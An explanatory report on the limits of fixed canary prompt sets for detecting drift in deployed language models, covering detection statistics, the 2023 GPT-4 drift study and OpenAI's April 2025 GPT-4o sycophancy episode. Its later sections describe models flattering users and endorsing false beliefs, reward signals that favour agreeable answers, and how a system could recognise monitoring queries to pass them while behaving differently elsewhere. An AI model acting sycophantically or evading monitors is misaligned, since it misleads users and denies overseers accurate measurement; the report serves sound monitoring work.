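# Coverage limits of canary test sets for detecting drift in deployed language models

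## What a canary set is, and why a fixed one cannot cover every change

A canary set is a fixed list of prompts that someone sends repeatedly to a deployed language model, scoring the answers the same way each time, to check whether the system has changed. It is named after the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of gas. A canary set differs from a canary deployment, in which engineers release new software to a few users first, and from canary strings, which benchmark makers put in their files so they can later tell whether a model trained on them.

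Companies run such sets because they mostly rent language models. A developer sends text to a provider's interface and gets text back, but can't see what happens in between. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, gives the example of a travel assistant told to recommend non-stop flights first. It does so for months, until the provider quietly updates the model and the assistant begins to ignore the instruction now and then. The logs show no errors, satisfaction scores dip, and weeks pass before anyone finds the pattern. The guide concludes that continuous testing with prompts is "the only reliable defence" against this.

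A fixed canary set may well be the best defence available, but its reliability is doubtful because it gives no guarantee about anything outside its list of prompts. In this report, drift means any lasting change after a baseline date in how the system answers, what its users ask, or what counts as a right answer, which is a lot for a few hundred prompts to cover.

### Why identical requests get different answers

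A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the logits into probabilities and draws one token. A setting with the name temperature governs how adventurous the draw is. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write the probability of token i at temperature T as

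P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the token's logit. Take two tokens with logits 2 and 1. At temperature 1 the first has a probability of 73%, at 0.5 it has 88%, and as the temperature approaches 0 it approaches certainty. So temperature 0 ought to remove the randomness.

In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which researchers gave an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers varied because the load on the server varied. A server processes requests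 in batches, whose size depends on how many other requests arrive. A different batch size changes the order in which the chips add the same numbers, which changes the rounding. When the researchers switched to routines whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Customers of commercial providers cannot rely on such routines. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, lists batching, silent model updates and replaced low-level code as reasons why identical calls return different text. Some models also don't let the operator of a canary set request temperature 0. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, for example, returns an error for any non-default temperature, according to the company's migration guide. Canary prompts are also noisier when the model assigns intermediate probabilities to tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token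 probabilities across several graphics processors and batch sizes and found negligible variation for probabilities near 0 or 1, but significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8.

### Baselines, false alarms and power

A model's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so a canary set needs a baseline, which is a record of scores from before the suspected change that is long enough to show this normal variation. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured the variation in two small models by running each prompt twenty or thirty times without changing anything. Two numbers describe any test that compares new scores with the baseline. The false alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed, and power is the probability of an alarm when a given change has happened.

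Limiting false alarms makes a canary set more likely to miss real declines. Suppose a set has 100 items, and the system has an independent 90% chance of passing each item on each run. The difference between two single runs through the set then has a standard deviation of about 4.2 percentage points. An operator who wants a false alarm rate of 2.5% must set the alarm threshold at a drop of about 8.3 points. If the true pass rate then falls from 90% to 85%, the test detects this fairly serious decline only about 24% of the time. Running every item ten times before the change and ten times after it lowers the threshold to 2.6 points and raises the detection rate to about 95%.

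Frequent testing produces more false alarms. An hourly test with a false alarm rate of 5% would produce about 438 a year. Chauvin and colleagues, who queried 189 commercial endpoints every hour, reported a change only when their statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean and also passed a fixed minimum. *PRISM* (2026), a system that maintains the prompts of business chatbots, uses a much looser rule. It reruns its whole test suite daily, treats any test that used to pass and now fails as drift, and then automatically repairs the prompt. With 100 independent tests that each pass 99% of the time, at least one would fail on 63% of days even if nothing had changed.

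### Where drift can lie

The most obvious place for a change is the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Many providers sell dated versions whose weights they promise not to change, but they deliberately reassign other model names to new versions. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* for 24 November 2026, the name "chat-latest" points to a new version, and more such updates will follow. A canary set run against that name over time would therefore compare different models.

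The deployment path around the weights consists of the product, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text), the settings, the router, the hardware and the sampling code. tianpan.co's *Provider-Side Safety Drift*, an engineering blog post, argues that providers retune their tooling and safety filters more often than the weights, and without renaming the model, but it gives no figures for how often this happens. Documented cases do show that these parts matter. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* tells developers that the default effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers, is "medium", down from "high" on Claude Opus 5. The newer model also runs behind an additional safety classifier for biology. Anthropic announced both changes with a new model, but a provider could make either one without changing the model's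 name.

Traffic, the requests that real users send, can also drift. The travel assistant may gain business customers who ask about visas and rail connections, which it handles badly. Its success rate then falls, but its canary scores stay the same because the canary questions are still about holiday flights.

A fixed canary set can also miss changes in the world. If an airline drops a non-stop route after the baseline date, a model that still recommends the flight will be wrong, but the answer key will mark it correct.

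The scorer, meaning the rule, program or judging model that turns an answer into a measurement, can also drift. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* uses the term "measurement drift" for conclusions that shift because someone edited the judge's prompt. Another post on tianpan.co (2026) recommends the popular practice of having a second language model grade the answers, which makes the scores depend on a second rented system.

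A fixed set of prompts with a fixed answer key can detect changes in the model's weights and the deployment path, but not changes in traffic or in the facts the answer key relies on. A change in the scorer also looks the same as a change in the model.

### Four conditions for detection

Even a change in the weights or the deployment path must meet four conditions before a canary set can reveal it. The travel assistant illustrates each one.

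A canary item can detect a change only if it triggers the changed behaviour. For example, if every item concerns hotels, or flights between cities with no non-stop service, the set won't detect a change to an instruction about non-stop flights, because that instruction never applies.

The answer to that item must differ from the old one. The assistant ignored its instruction only occasionally, so a single run of even a perfectly chosen item will usually produce the old, correct answer.

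The scorer must detect the difference. A rule that only checks whether the answer names a valid flight will pass both a connecting flight and a non-stop one. *RADE* (2026), a framework for routing requests in language-model systems, proposes measuring drift between two versions as the probability that a request gets a different type of outcome, such as an answer, an abstention or a referral to a human. The paper acknowledges that this measure cannot detect a change in an answer's content when the outcome type stays the same. The travel assistant gave an answer both before and after the change, so its drift on this measure is zero.

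Averages can also hide a change. Suppose a set has 50 legitimate requests and 50 forbidden ones, and the system at first refuses 5 of the legitimate ones and 48 of the forbidden ones, then later refuses 10 and 43. It has got worse on both kinds of request, but the total number of refusals is still 53.

Finally, the difference must exceed the normal variation between runs. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, given a prompt for a database function, passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the provider may have silently changed its infrastructure. That is possible, but a model that writes unsafe code in one run out of ten would also pass and then fail 9% of the time on any one prompt. With twenty such prompts, at least one would show this pattern in about 85% of two-day comparisons. Only repeated runs on both days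 could distinguish the two explanations.

### The probability that every run misses

The first three conditions fit into one number per item. Let qₓ be the probability that one run of item x shows the change, meaning that the scorer records something other than what the old system would have earned. One run fails to show the change with probability 1 − qₓ. If runs are independent, r runs of that item all fail to show it with probability (1 − qₓ)ʳ. For a set of n items, each run r times, the probabilities multiply:

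P(all runs miss) = (1 − q₁)ʳ × (1 − q₂)ʳ × … × (1 − qₙ)ʳ = ∏ₓ (1 − qₓ)ʳ

A request-level fault affects a share of requests for reasons unrelated to their content, such as which server handles them. If it affects 1% of requests and always visibly spoils the answer, then qₓ is 0.01 for every item. If fifty items are run once each, the probability that no run encounters the fault is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. With ten runs each, it falls to 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. A 95% chance of encountering the fault at least once takes 299 runs, whether the operator sends 299 prompts once each or one prompt 299 times.

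An input-conditional change is different, because repeated runs can detect it only if some item has a qₓ above zero. Suppose the assistant goes wrong only in conversations longer than forty turns, and every canary item is a single question. Then every qₓ is zero, every factor in the product is 1, and the set misses the change however large r is. If the set also includes one long conversation on which the change shows half the time, five runs reduce the probability of a miss to 3%.

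The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If a router always sends the same customer to the same server, and 1% of servers are faulty, there is a 99% chance that all of that customer's runs land on a good server, so the 299 runs are no more likely to reach a faulty server than a single run.

It also leaves out the noise, and the omission flatters the canary set. Any alarm on the changed system is either one that the old system would have set off too, or one that needed at least one run to show the change. Hence

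power ≤ false alarm rate + 1 − ∏ₓ (1 − qₓ)ʳ

For the fifty items run once, with a false alarm rate of 5%, power is at most about 45%. When every qₓ is zero, power cannot exceed the false alarm rate, because any alarm is due to chance.

### Some change escapes any finite set

No practical canary set can bring some qₓ above zero for every possible change. Chauvin and colleagues, following earlier work, treat two systems as equivalent only if their answers have the same distribution for every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, so even a large set covers almost none of them.

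No finite canary set can detect every possible change to a deployed model. An operator could put a small program in front of the model that compares each incoming request with the canary list, sends listed requests to the old model, and sends all others to a new one. The combined system would match the old system on every canary item in every run but differ elsewhere. Adding items to the set would not close the gap, because the program could use the longer list in the same way.

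Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could recognise monitoring queries and give consistent responses only to those. A narrow test can also miss changes that aren't meant to deceive. For example, if a provider shortens answers at busy hours by making the model more likely to stop, the first token stays the same, so a test that reads only the first token will not detect the change.

However, the construction shows only that a change can escape the list, not how often one does. Someone picked that system by hand to defeat the list. A system drawn at random from all conceivable systems would almost certainly disagree with the old one on the very first canary item. Real changes, which fit neither case, come from a fairly small repertoire of further training, compression, edited instructions, new filters and faulty servers. Many of these affect answers far from their target. Further training,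 for example, typically shifts all of a model's weights, which is why even one-letter prompts can reveal it. How good a canary set is therefore depends on which changes providers actually make, which cannot be worked out by logic alone.

### A limit on all-purpose tests

The fourth condition applies even to goodness-of-fit tests, which seem suited to detecting unspecified drift because they check whether data come from a given distribution without requiring a specified alternative. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* (*Annals of Statistics*), proved that every such test has good power only in a limited set of directions.

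A direction is one way of departing from the expected distribution: a shift of the average, say, or a wider spread. Two directions are orthogonal if, roughly, neither contains any part of the other. Janssen's sharpest statement concerns any list of orthogonal directions and any test with false alarm rate α. For each direction, take the largest gap between the test's power and α over all departures of size up to K. Then

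sum of the squared gaps ≤ α(1 − α)(exp(K²) − 1)

So a test's total power across orthogonal directions is limited. With α at 5% and K at 2, the right-hand side is about 2.5. A test built for one known direction would have a power of 64% at that distance. Each direction in which a test has a power of 50% adds 0.45², or about 0.2, to the left-hand side, so no test can reach even that power in more than 12 orthogonal directions. The contributions from all the other directions together cannot exceed what remains of the 2.5.

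The result applies only partly to canary sets. It concerns small departures, measured in units that shrink as the sample grows, and *New Tests of Uniformity on the Compact Classical Groups* (2016) describes the finding as well known with that same qualifier. At K = 3 the ceiling has already risen from 12 directions to about 1,900, and many standard tests approach full power against a fixed departure as data accumulate. Janssen also works with an idealised normal model and with continuous distributions on a line, whereas answers of limited length form a finite, though enormous, collection. Most importantly, his limit applies to data that the tester has. More data will eventually expose a small shift on a canary item, but no amount of it will expose a shift on a prompt that nobody sends.

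The need to choose which changes to detect does carry over to canary sets. Janssen (2003), in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, points out that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard all-purpose method, is roughly speaking most sensitive to deviations of the median. An operator who applied it to the lengths of canary answers would readily detect that the typical answer had grown, but would be slower to detect that a few answers had become very long while others had shrunk. Letting the data pick which deviations to test for does not avoid the choice, since no adaptive test is superior overall, according to Janssen. He advises statisticians to decide which alternatives matter most and to concentrate the test's power on those. Operators of a canary set make that decision, deliberately or not, when they choose the prompts and the scorer.

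### Does movement always come from the provider?

The problem so far has been changes that canary scores miss, but practitioners also make a strong claim about scores that do move. The tianpan.co post recommends running fifty to a few hundred deliberately borderline prompts daily, with a refusal rate for each category. It argues that the set need not resemble real traffic because the prompts never change, so "any movement in its outputs is provider movement, by construction".

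This construction rules out users as a cause of score changes, but several causes other than drift remain. Random variation changes the scores every day, as the Feynman experiment showed. The provider's servers cause some of that variation, but it is not drift. A revised judging model changes the scores even when the answers stay the same. If the system can search the web, new pages also change the scores.

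Companies that sit between a team and the model's developer can also cause changes. OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers' models, announced that from 22 June 2026 it would pass on an effort setting to Claude 4.6 and newer models, which it had previously ignored. A team that had always included the setting could have seen its canary scores jump that day, even though its prompts and the model name were the same and Anthropic had changed nothing. Even if "provider" is taken to include the gateway, a team that complained to Anthropic would have contacted the wrong company.

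Changes in the team's own software can also shift canary results. Klu (2026), a vendor of tools for language-model applications, advises customers to rule out a gateway update, an edited prompt template or a new version of a software dependency before they report an incident. It also suggests replaying the failing prompts on a pinned older version of the model or with a second provider, which adds a control that the fixed prompts lack on their own. If results from both systems change on the same day, the cause is probably something they share, which is usually the team's own code or its scorer.

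## The 2023 study of GPT-4: a test set made only of prime numbers

Canary scores can mislead about how a model has changed, even when everyone knows that the provider has changed it. The best-known case dates from the summer of 2023. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023), users had complained since May that OpenAI's GPT-4 was struggling with things it used to do well. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, replied that the company made each version smarter than the last and that heavier users noticed more faults. On 18 July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported measurements that seemed to confirm the users' complaints.

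They sent the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI offered both versions of each model to developers under their dates, so nobody needed a test to learn that the models differed. The study therefore shows what fixed question sets reveal about a known change, and leaves open how soon they would have caught a silent one. The first version of the paper covered four tasks:

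| Task | Prompts | What the score counts | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 500 | correct answers | 97.6% to 2.4% | 7.4% to 86.8% |
| Sensitive questions | 100 | direct answers | 21% to 5% | 2% to 8% |
| Programming problems | 50 | code that an online judge accepts unedited | 52% to 10% | 22% to 2% |
| Visual puzzles | 467 | exact matches | up about 2 points, to 27.4% | up about 2 points, to 12.2% |

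The models were not supposed to answer the sensitive questions, so a lower score is better. The researchers also put each question inside a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, which asked the model to play an amoral chatbot. Between March and June, GPT-4's rate of direct answers to the jailbroken questions fell from 78% to 31%, a drop of 47 points, compared with 16 points for the plain questions. GPT-3.5 answered more of the plain questions in June than in March and slightly fewer of the jailbroken ones (96%, down from 100%), but these differences of six and four questions in a hundred could be chance.

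### Every number was prime

The prime-number result made headlines. Confino (2023) reported in Fortune that ChatGPT's success rate on a simple maths problem had fallen from 98% to 2%. A typical prompt asked whether 17077 is prime and told the model to think step by step, an instruction known as chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4's March version wrote out four steps and correctly concluded that it is. The June version wrote only "No". Its answers across the whole set averaged 3.8 characters, down from 821. Chen and colleagues suggested that the June version no longer followed the instruction to reason.

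Within a week, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out a flaw in the test. Their post *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, notes that all 500 numbers were prime. A program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor then tested the models on 500 composite numbers, which are products of smaller numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", while GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They judged all four models "equally awful" at the task.

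Some round numbers show what this does to a test set. Suppose the March version calls 95% of all numbers prime, whatever they are, and the June version calls 5% of them prime. The number of correct answers is then:

| | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 475 | 25 |
| 500 composites | 25 | 475 |

An operator who tests only primes sees accuracy fall from 95% to 5% after the update, while one who tests only composites sees it rise from 5% to 95%. On a set of 1,000 numbers split evenly between the two, the model gets 500 right both before and after. Repeating the runs will not separate the two averages, even though the model has reversed about nine answers in ten.

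The all-prime set was therefore excellent at detecting that the model had changed. Its only weakness was in identifying the cause, because a model that had lost the ability to test for primes and a model that had switched its default guess would both have failed it. The balanced set is a fairer test of ability, but an operator who tracked only overall accuracy on it would have missed the change. Answer length would have revealed the change on any of the three sets.

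### What the revised paper found

The researchers published a second version on 1 August. According to a reply in the comments at AI as Normal Technology, they made the update in response to the critique, and the revised paper cites it. They kept the 500 primes and added 500 composites, drawn uniformly from all those between 1,000 and 20,000. Its breakdown of the answers gives these accuracies:

| | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
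|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% | 14.8% | 86.8% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% | 84.4% | 65.6% |
| All 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |

The first version had reported 7.4% on the primes for GPT-3.5 in March, half of what the revision implies. The journal version, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2024, leads with the 84% instead of the 97.6%.

The June results for GPT-4 support the critics' claim, since the model called 98.7% of all the numbers composite. The March results don't, because the model got 70% of the composites right, which it could not have done by almost always guessing "prime".

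The two teams probably disagreed because they picked different composites. About two-thirds of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5, so the last digit alone shows that they aren't prime. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to rule out that shortcut, so they used only products of two primes above 30. Only about 5% of the composites in the range qualify. A model that classified numbers as composite if they were even or ended in 5, and as prime otherwise, would score 67% on the uniform sample, close to the 70% that GPT-4 achieved in March, and 0% on Narayanan and Kapoor's sample.

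The answers printed in the revised paper fit this explanation. The March version correctly rejected 16450 and 9175, but wrongly claimed that 4323 is not divisible by 3. However, neither team tested the explanation directly. If it is right, "balanced" does not describe a test set precisely enough. A set of half primes and half uniformly drawn composites gives a fall of 33 points, but if the composites were all difficult, accuracy would be roughly 50% on both dates.

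The teams also disagreed about whether the March version had been reasoning. When asked about 19997, its output listed the primes up to 139 and included the claim that none of them divides the number. Chen and colleagues present this as correct reasoning, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider it pretence because the model listed the divisions without carrying any of them out. Telling the March version to think step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, while the same instruction made practically no difference to the June version. The March increase is good evidence that the written steps helped, but most of the gain may have come from checking the last digit.

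The choice of items also affected the measured drift in the revision's second arithmetic task, which was to count the happy numbers in an interval. (A number is happy if replacing it repeatedly with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.) Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and that the June version answered "one" most of the time. Their breakdown of the answers implies that accuracy fell from about 88% to 76% on intervals with exactly one happy number, and from about 76% to 4% on intervals with two. An operator who tested only intervals with one happy number would therefore have reported a modest decline.

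### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished what a model can do from what it does in response to a given prompt. In their account, a model gets its capabilities from its first, very expensive round of training, while its behaviour depends heavily on fine-tuning, the cheaper training that companies regularly repeat afterwards. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that nothing in the paper showed a loss of capability. They still held that view in slides from October, after the revision (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023).

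They are right that the all-prime test did not show such a loss. The revised figures are harder to dismiss, because on a mix of primes and ordinary composites the March version was clearly better than guessing and the June version was not. A canary set with fixed wording cannot show whether a different prompt would have restored the lost accuracy.

Nobody outside OpenAI knew the cause. Kapoor speculated in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that fine-tuning had exposed the model to more composites than primes. In the same article, Kathleen McKeown of Columbia University suggested that safety training might have had the side effect of making it terse about mathematics. Zou said it was very difficult to tell whether the models were getting better or worse in general. Zaharia confirmed to the critics that the paper did not accuse OpenAI of degrading GPT-4 on purpose.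 On 20 July, OpenAI acknowledged that performance on some tasks might get worse even though most of its metrics had improved.

Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that the distinction between capability and behaviour does little to help a business that relied on the old behaviour. A prompt that worked in March could stop working in June even if the model still had the capability.

### Code that failed because of its wrapping

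The programming task had a different problem. It used the 50 newest "easy" exercises from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. The researchers asked the model for only code and sent its whole answer to the site's automatic judge. In June, GPT-4 began putting three backquotes before and after its code, which is the Markdown that chat windows use to display code. The judge tried to run the backquotes as part of the program and rejected it.

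Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study had not evaluated whether the code was correct, so the model's attempt to be helpful counted against it. This is slightly inaccurate, because the judge did run the code against tests, but a correct program inside backquotes still failed. Simon Willison, a software engineer quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023), also complained about the backquotes.

In the revision, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and submitted the code again. GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June under this scoring, whereas it had fallen from 52% to 10% under the original scoring. GPT-3.5's rate went from 46% to 48%. With only 50 problems, chance alone could produce an 18-point gap in up to about one comparison in fifteen, so the improvement is less certain than the change in formatting.

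The researchers didn't withdraw their complaint. The prompt had asked for code only, and the June version ignored that instruction. This matters to a company whose software runs the answer directly, but hardly at all to a programmer who copies the code out of a chat window. An operator should therefore keep both the strict score, which shows that the company's software will break, and the lenient score, which shows that stripping three backquotes will fix it.

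Strict scoring can also exaggerate an improvement. The revision included 7,405 questions that require information from several Wikipedia passages. The models answered them through LangChain, a software framework, and GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In the example that Chen and colleagues give, the March version had found the right answer but not put it in the format that LangChain expected, so the software returned an error message. At least part of the increase therefore came from better formatting rather than greater knowledge.

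### Changed answers behind steady scores

The revision also compared the two versions' answers item by item, which often showed far more change than accuracy did. On 340 questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.5 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. GPT-3.5's accuracy moved by less than a point, while 27.9% of its answers changed. Some new answers corrected old mistakes and others introduced new ones, and these cancelled out in the average.

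Chen and colleagues also measured how much answers to 1,506 opinion-poll questions normally vary between runs. Two runs of GPT-3.5's March version disagreed on 2.8% of answers, and two runs of its June version disagreed on 7.0%. Between the March and June versions, 27% of answers changed. Poll questions have no correct answers, so measuring accuracy could not have detected this change. GPT-4 changed more. It offered an opinion on 97.6% of the questions in March but only 22.1% in June, usually because it declined to give one.

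### An earlier remedy

Chen, Zaharia and Zou had described a better way of reporting such changes two years earlier, in *Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai et al., 2021). In the spring of 2020 and again in the spring of 2021, they and their colleagues ran the same datasets through commercial services that classify text, faces and speech. Accuracy rose or fell by more than one percentage point in 12 of 36 combinations of service and dataset. Most of these changes were between one and three points, but the accuracy of Google's speech service changed by more than 20 points on one set of spoken digits.

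Chen, Cai and colleagues argued that accuracy was too coarse a measure. IBM's speech service had lost 7 points on another set of digits, and a large part of the loss came from hearing "four" as "five". They recommended comparing confusion matrices. A confusion matrix C has an entry Cᵢⱼ for the share of items whose true label is i and to which the service gives the label j. The change between two dates is

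ΔC = C(new) − C(old)

and the change in accuracy is the sum of the entries on the diagonal of ΔC, where i and j are the same. For GPT-4 on the revised set of 1,000 numbers, the share of composites correctly called composite rose by 14.7 points and the share of primes correctly called prime fell by 47.6. The sum is −32.9, which is the fall from 84.0% to 51.1%. The other entries reveal what accuracy hides: primes called composite rose by 47.9 points, and composites called prime fell by 14.6. Anyone who saw those four numbers would have recognised a shift towards "composite".

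The method needs items of every kind, though, and a set made only of primes can fill just one row of the matrix. It also needs more queries than measuring a single accuracy figure does. Chen, Cai and colleagues reduced the number of queries with an algorithm that sends more of them where the service's answers are more uncertain. In some tests, it matched the precision of random sampling with up to 90% fewer queries. Monitoring has since moved from comparing accuracy months apart towards hourly checks of token probabilities, like those of Chauvin and colleagues.

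## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a trait the tests did not score

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that had done well in most of the company's tests but made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them when it should have corrected them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early usage data and user feedback had made the problem clear, and staff edited the system prompt late that night to dampen the behaviour. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

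### What changed in training

OpenAI adjusts its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers. The company had already admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback in a shorter account a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

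OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the contributions. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases. A canary prompt sent from an account with no history could not have triggered that effect.

### What the checks measured

| Check before release | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on datasets for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
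| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Did not block the launch |
| A/B tests (some users get the new version) | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Impressions from long hands-on use | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |

None of these checks tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not part of the launch process. The datasets did cover personality, but including a personality category does not ensure that anyone scores a particular trait such as sycophancy.

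The A/B test had a further weakness, because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that the new reward used. If users reward agreement, training on this signal makes the model more agreeable, and the test may well have detected that change but counted it as an improvement.

The expert testers came closest to catching the problem. Some worried about the model's tone and style, although none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Willison (2025), a software engineer, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B results override the testers' concerns. OpenAI agrees that launching was a mistake. But it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and it does not report how often testers had similar concerns about the ones that turned out fine. Without that false alarm rate, nobody outside the company can tell how much weight the testers'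 concerns deserved.

### One prompt, two answers

Suppose a canary item reads: "I teach my pupils that you can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. How long is it?" Before an update, the model answers that the wall is about 21,000 kilometres long, including all its branches, and adds that nobody can see it from the Moon. After the update, it gives the same length but praises the teacher for sharing such a memorable fact instead of correcting the claim.

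| Scorer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right length | 1 | 1 |
| Answers instead of refusing | 1 | 1 |
| Corrects the false belief | 1 | 0 |

A scorer that looks only for the length gives both answers full marks, so the item's qₓ, the probability that one run shows the change, is zero. A scorer based on users' preferences might even rate the second answer higher. Scoring only the facts also misses the change when a model becomes curt or wordy, or starts to lecture, while its facts stay correct.

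More prompts do not help if the scorer does not measure the property that changed. Suppose that, on twenty prompts of this kind, the model corrects the false belief 90% of the time before the update and 40% afterwards. An operator who counts corrections and raises an alarm when the count falls by at least five will detect the change about 98% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. An operator who checks only response lengths would detect the change no more often than chance, even with twenty thousand prompts.

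### Adding a score for sycophancy

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, the trait it had not scored, to its launch process. It also promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good, and to give hands-on testing more weight. It planned to offer some users an early "alpha" version of certain updates.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model in August, reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic and could draw out a bad response, which is close to a canary set. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on live traffic, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paid users. Its score on the fixed set was 64%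 lower than GPT-4o's, so the two measurements roughly agree, which is decent evidence that the fixed set reflected real behavior.

However, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. Training against a score tends to remove the kinds of flattery that the grader detects and may leave the others. If the live measurement relied on a similar grader, it would miss those other kinds too.

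Sycophancy also consists of several traits. *ELEPHANT* (2025) measured how often models protect a user's self-image when they give advice. On average, they offered emotional validation in 76% of cases and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90%, far more often than human advisers did. The Great Wall item would not detect either habit. *PARROT* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark, Syco-bench, which has separate tests for behaviors such as picking sides in a dispute and going along with delusions. The correlations between its tests were below 0.3, so the results of one test account for less than 9% of the variation in another. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses a separate benchmark for each of three traits: giving up correct answers under pressure, echoing opinions, and siding with the user in personal conflicts.

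Even a well-chosen score depends on details its designer may consider incidental. Benchmarks typically fix the number of turns and the wording of the user's objection, but *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work in which phrasing the user's input as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed the measured sycophancy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports a difference between the chat product and the developer interface, so a company that runs its canary set through the developer interface may get a score that does not hold for ChatGPT.

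The grader must also tell flattery from justified agreement, because the model would have had nothing to correct if the teacher's belief had been true. To make this distinction, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labels the validity of each user's claim before any model answers. It is less clear whether such graders match what people experience as sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), a review, found no study in its sample that had specifically measured human perception of it.

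### The next unscored traits

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that users found GPT-5 too cold. On 15 August 2025, OpenAI made the model friendlier, with phrases such as "Good question". Dataconomy's *GPT-5 is now friendlier than before* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. If those tests were right, an operator who watched only the new sycophancy score would have missed this deliberate change of tone.

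In October, OpenAI published two more scores, one for answers that encourage emotional dependence and one for answers to people who show signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the ChatGPT model of 15 August scored 0.507 on the first and 0.273 on the second, where 1 is perfect. An updated model of 3 October scored 0.976 and 0.926. The tests did not exist when the August model launched, so OpenAI ran them on it later. The August model behaved better in ordinary use than its scores suggest, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly. But the scores still show a serious weakness that no launch score had covered.

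A less serious case followed in November. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users complained GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and that a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few of its answers asked colleagues to include it in the check. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch. OpenAI later traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward had favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere. The habit had nevertheless spread to answers without that personality.

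One line of code can count mentions of goblins, but nobody had a reason to count them before they appeared. Adding a score after each surprise lets the tests detect that trait but does not limit how large the next surprise can be. Ten yes-or-no scores sort answers into at most 1,024 classes, and a change that keeps every answer in the same class leaves all ten scores unchanged.

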